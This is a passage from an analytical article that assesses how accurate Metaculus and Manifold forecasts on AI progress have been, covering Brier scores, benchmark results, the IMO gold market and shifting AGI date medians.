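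| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction on AI questions was no better than always predicting 50%. In the discussion of Leong's post, Grilo suggested that this might be what Raveh had in mind. But with only 13 questions, one surprise can change the average Brier score a lot. If an event that the crowd gave a 10% chance had happened, the average would have risen by 0.06.

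The Metaculus Prediction seems to get better at longer range, probably because the set of questions changes. Only long-running questions can have a score a year before they resolve, and Grilo found that these tend to resolve yes less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. The three-year row covers a single question, on which the Community Prediction was slightly on the wrong side of 50% and the Metaculus Prediction was almost exactly right.

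*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that, on other topics too, there are few public records of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead. Grilo found only eight Metaculus questions on any subject with scores five years before resolution. The Community Prediction averaged 0.278 on them, worse than a coin flip, but eight questions are far too few to show that five-year forecasts are worthless.

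On Manifold, the longer a market ran, the less skill it showed a few days after opening. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* concludes that at that point, a market that will resolve in a year contains almost no information beyond the base rate. Skill three days before resolution rose with a market's length, which puzzled the author. At least part of the difference is due to timing, because the early and late measurements are only a day apart in a week-long market but nearly a year apart in a year-long one, which leaves far more time for news to arrive.

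A commenter found a more serious problem. The author had selected markets by their final number of traders and actual resolution date, which forecasters couldn't have known at the time. This look-ahead bias can make good forecasts look bad on questions that take a long time to resolve. Suppose 100 markets each have a 30% chance of resolving yes, and all are priced at 30%. Fifteen resolve yes early, another 15 resolve yes late, and 70 resolve no at the deadline. The prices are perfectly calibrated across all 100 markets, but only 18% of the 85 long-lasting ones resolve yes. Measured against that base rate, the prices have a skill of about −0.1 because the sample leaves out the markets that resolved yes early.

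The finding that early skill falls with market length is therefore unreliable, although distant events probably are harder to predict. The problem affects the 0.165 figure for AI markets less, because that figure uses a snapshot taken a fixed three days after opening and isn't limited to markets of a particular length. The author's two filters still affect it.

The author accepted the criticism and first planned to correct the post within hours. But Manifold overwrites a market's original closing date when the market resolves early, so the author couldn't simply filter by planned length instead. Fixing the bias while keeping the same markets in all three snapshots would have made the results hard to interpret. The author then decided to turn the post back into a draft, which hides it from readers, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

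## Did the platforms expect AI progress too late or too soon?

Metaculus users expected too many AI developments to happen by their deadlines, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. More recent forecasts from outside the two platforms have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Metaculus's median date for AGI is about 27 years earlier than it was at the start of 2022, though it has moved later several times since.

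### Deadlines, dates and quantities

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. He used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before most outcomes had become obvious.

Forty-one of the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, typically two or three months away. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of them would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent, there was a 2.5% chance of a total that low. But a slow year can delay many AI developments at once, so the real chance was higher. Dillon called the evidence weak.

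The forecasts were about 16 percentage points too high on average. With hindsight, subtracting 16 points from each would have improved the Brier score from 0.203 to about 0.178. The error may have little to do with AI, though. Early prices on Manifold were about eight points too high across all topics, and Hoga and Lehmann found inflated forecasts on Metaculus questions that could resolve early only as a yes. Some of Dillon's questions also resolved no apparently because nobody had attempted the task. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question required.

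The questions about dates also suggest that forecasters expected progress too soon. Dillon looked at all 41, including those still open. Forecasters had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis. Even on the lowest reading of those forecasts, about six of the 11 should have resolved. Only four had, though commenters thought a fifth question should have as well. Of all 41 questions, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast, but the resolved questions are mostly the early ones because a question stays open when its event is running late.

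On 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than forecast eight times and slower eight times. But the forecasts were badly overconfident. Only two results landed in the middle half of the forecast distribution, when eight should have. Well-calibrated forecasts on independent questions would miss that often about once in 480 tries. Widening these forecasts would have helped, but shifting them towards faster or slower progress would not have.

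### Benchmarks and other measures

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) studied questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned, with prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto measured the percentile at which each result fell in the Metaculus Prediction's distribution when the question closed. A result at the 90th percentile means progress was much faster than forecasters thought likely. If the forecasts were unbiased and well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

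Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions taken together, but the direction of the errors varied by topic. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark result is more relevant to AGI than the others. Prieto points out that the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and that paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Some of the largest forecasting errors on the computing questions came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributes to pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

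The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the range scores 0. The average for all of Metaculus's resolved number and date questions was 2.17. Forecasts on an earlier set of AI questions had scored 1.766, but only 11 of those questions were about numbers or dates.

Peter Mühlbacher, who worked on Metaculus's own 2023 analysis, thought the comparison with 2.17 was unfair because many tournament questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Prieto agreed this was an important caveat. Mühlbacher also warned against reading too much into the finding that only about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. A perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because it gives less probability than the even spread to unlikely totals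 like 2 and 12.

Mühlbacher then asked how likely the benchmark error was to recur. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but he didn't assume this would continue, because he had started to learn from the experience and other forecasters probably had too.

Dillon's and Prieto's findings don't really conflict, because most of Dillon's questions were about whether a particular event would happen within months, while Prieto's benchmark questions were about how high a score would go. Both found forecasts that were too narrow. When a tournament forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

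### The market on Olympiad gold

Prices can move a lot before a question resolves, as they did in Manifold's long-running market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which had attracted about 2,900 traders by July 2025. The market grew out of a disagreement between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded that he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and that Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

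| Time | Price of "yes" | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet the opening price down |
| July 2024 | About 69% | Google DeepMind announced silver-medal results |
| January 2025 | 81–85% | OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | The 2025 contest was about to begin |
| Later in July 2025 | About 26% | There was no news of a successful attempt |
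| After OpenAI's announcement in July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI reported a gold-medal score |

In 2022, the market's 40% was much closer to the outcome than either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's estimate. But the trader who had pushed the price down complained that the bet would lock up their mana for years. Others who thought 40% was too high had the same reason not to bet, so the price may have been higher than traders' actual estimates.

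The price was also more accurate in January 2025, at 85%, than just before the announcement, at 26%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.02 and 0.55 on this question. The later drop in price may have been reasonable, because a YES resolution required more than mathematical ability. DeepMind's system had taken days to solve some problems in 2024, while contestants get 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Traders also wondered whether any company would enter, and whether the problems would suit AI.

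The result was also close. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If another of the six had been very hard, the models might have missed gold.

The market's rules were open to dispute. Christiano's forecast was about a system built before the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky's was about whether the ability would exist by the end of 2025. The market's creator said Manifold would resolve it yes if either man acknowledged success. A version for "sweepstakes" currency had already closed because its criteria weren't good enough. After the contest, a trader who had bought "yes" in the main market reported a profit, and the mathematics option in Manifold's *Will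 an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved yes.

### Forecasts from outside the platforms

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
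| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Metaculus did worse in Prieto's tournament, where benchmarks consistently progressed faster than forecast. The revenue forecast was far too low, whereas Prieto's forecasters had slightly overestimated economic measures.

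Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. Their low forecasts did not reflect a general doubt about AI, since half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

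By late 2026 the errors were larger. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public. Todd had been more bullish than most members of one forecasting panel, but had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

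Part of this comparison has the same selection effect as Dillon's date questions. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too slow by July, but it can't be shown to be too fast until the year is over. This effect is too small to explain the largest errors. Todd also counts cases where forecasters were right, such as not expecting large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

Todd didn't score Metaculus or Manifold, and nobody seems to have published a similar check of whether the platforms' forecasts on AI questions that resolved in 2026 were too fast or too slow. The outside forecasts make it plausible that the platforms' users also underestimated recent progress on benchmarks and revenue, but they may have done better or worse than the people Todd studied.

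### The moving date of AGI

The harder of Metaculus's two AGI questions, the one that includes robotics, is still open, so nobody can score its forecasts. Its median has changed a lot, however:

| When forecast | Median date | Approximate years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| July 2022 | June 2036 | 14 |
| September 2022 | July 2043 | 21 |
| Early 2023 | October 2031 | 9 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
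| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| About July 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

The first and fourth rows come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the two rows from early 2026 come from Longterm Wiki's stored copies of the question. A LessWrong commenter reported the medians for July and September 2022. The most recent figure comes from a Metaculus listing, where the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

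Nearly all of the net change happened between early 2022 and early 2023. Over the next three years the median moved 18 months later, and then between February and July 2026 it moved 29 months earlier. Both shifts are small compared with the middle half of the distribution, which spans eight and a half years.

Some of the movement may reflect changes in who was forecasting rather than people changing their minds. The number of forecasters on the weak AGI question grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 in early 2023.

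According to The Decoder, the weak question's median was October 2042 in early 2022 and January 2026 a year later. January 2026 passed without a resolution, and by about July the median was September 2027. If September 2027 is right, the 2022 median was about 15 years too late and the 2023 median was less than two years too early. The 2023 miss is weak evidence of a bias towards early dates, because even a well-calibrated median should be too early half the time.

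### Were the changes predictable?

In April 2022, after Metaculus's AGI date had moved earlier by about five years, Yudkowsky complained about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus users would produce a saner forecast if they predicted what the site's forecast would be three years later. He was suggesting that if forecasters know they will probably move their AGI date earlier next year, they should move it earlier now.

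The date fell again in May, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that handled both language and games. In response, one forecaster on the weak question moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. Yudkowsky counted the fall as a successful prediction. A commenter who agreed with him argued that Gato only combined components already published, so the Metaculus date should have fallen earlier.

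Another commenter replied that a large move was easy to foresee. They gave an 80% chance that the median would come forward by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move back by five years. Both happened within months. Predicting that a volatile number will move doesn't show much skill, and Yudkowsky hadn't given the kind of scored forecast that Jotto999 had asked for. The commenter conceded that some of Metaculus's movements are predictable, because most forecasters are unpaid and have little time to keep their forecasts consistent.

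SimonM tested for slow updating in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all topics. If forecasters react slowly to news, a rise in the Community Prediction one day should tend to be followed by another rise. Instead, changes generally tended to reverse, probably because forecasts on questions with few users are noisy. On the largest questions, forecasts tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction the next day, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but the effect had vanished after two days. This is good evidence against slow reactions over a few days, but it doesn't rule out forecasters taking years to accept that AI is progressing faster than they thought.

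A steady drift in one direction can also be perfectly rational, as Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains. A rational forecast must equal the average of what the forecaster expects to believe later, but the possible changes don't have to be symmetrical. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by a deadline. By tomorrow, there is an 80/81 chance that nothing will have happened and the forecast will fall to 19%, and a 1/81 chance that the event will have happened and the forecast will jump to 100%. The average is:

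(80/81) × 19% + (1/81) × 100% = 20%

The forecast will almost certainly fall, but lowering it to 19% today would be a mistake. An observer would usually see it fall day after day and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was slow.

This example can't explain why forecast dates for AGI moved earlier while no AGI had arrived. Time passing without AGI normally pushes the date later. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year that began without it, for instance, each year without it would make the median date one year later. Something other than the passage of time must have moved the date earlier, most obviously the rapid progress of language models.

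Lewis's argument also applies when forecasters have lopsided expectations about new evidence, which could explain some of the change. Imagine a forecaster in early 2022 who thought there was a two-thirds chance that the next year's evidence would point to 2031, and a one-third chance that it would point to 2109. Their average date would be 2057, and they would rationally see a two-thirds chance of it moving 26 years earlier, which is about as large as the real change. But it seems unlikely that many forecasters expected one year's evidence to shift their estimate so much, or saw a one-in-three chance that it would push their date for AGI into the next century. The calculation also applies to averages, while Metaculus shows medians, which don't have to follow the same rule.

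Slow updating in 2022 is therefore a reasonable explanation, though not the only one. One commenter on Lewis's argument guessed that a pattern like Metaculus's was about twice as likely if forecasters were slow to update as if they were rational, but admitted the number was made up. If that guess were right, someone who began at even odds should conclude there was a two-thirds chance that the forecasters were slow.

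The dates since then don't show the same pattern. Someone who thought in early 2023 that Metaculus forecasters were still reacting too slowly would have chosen a date earlier than their median of October 2031. But by February 2026 the median had moved later, to April 2033, and it didn't move earlier than October 2031 until the following months.
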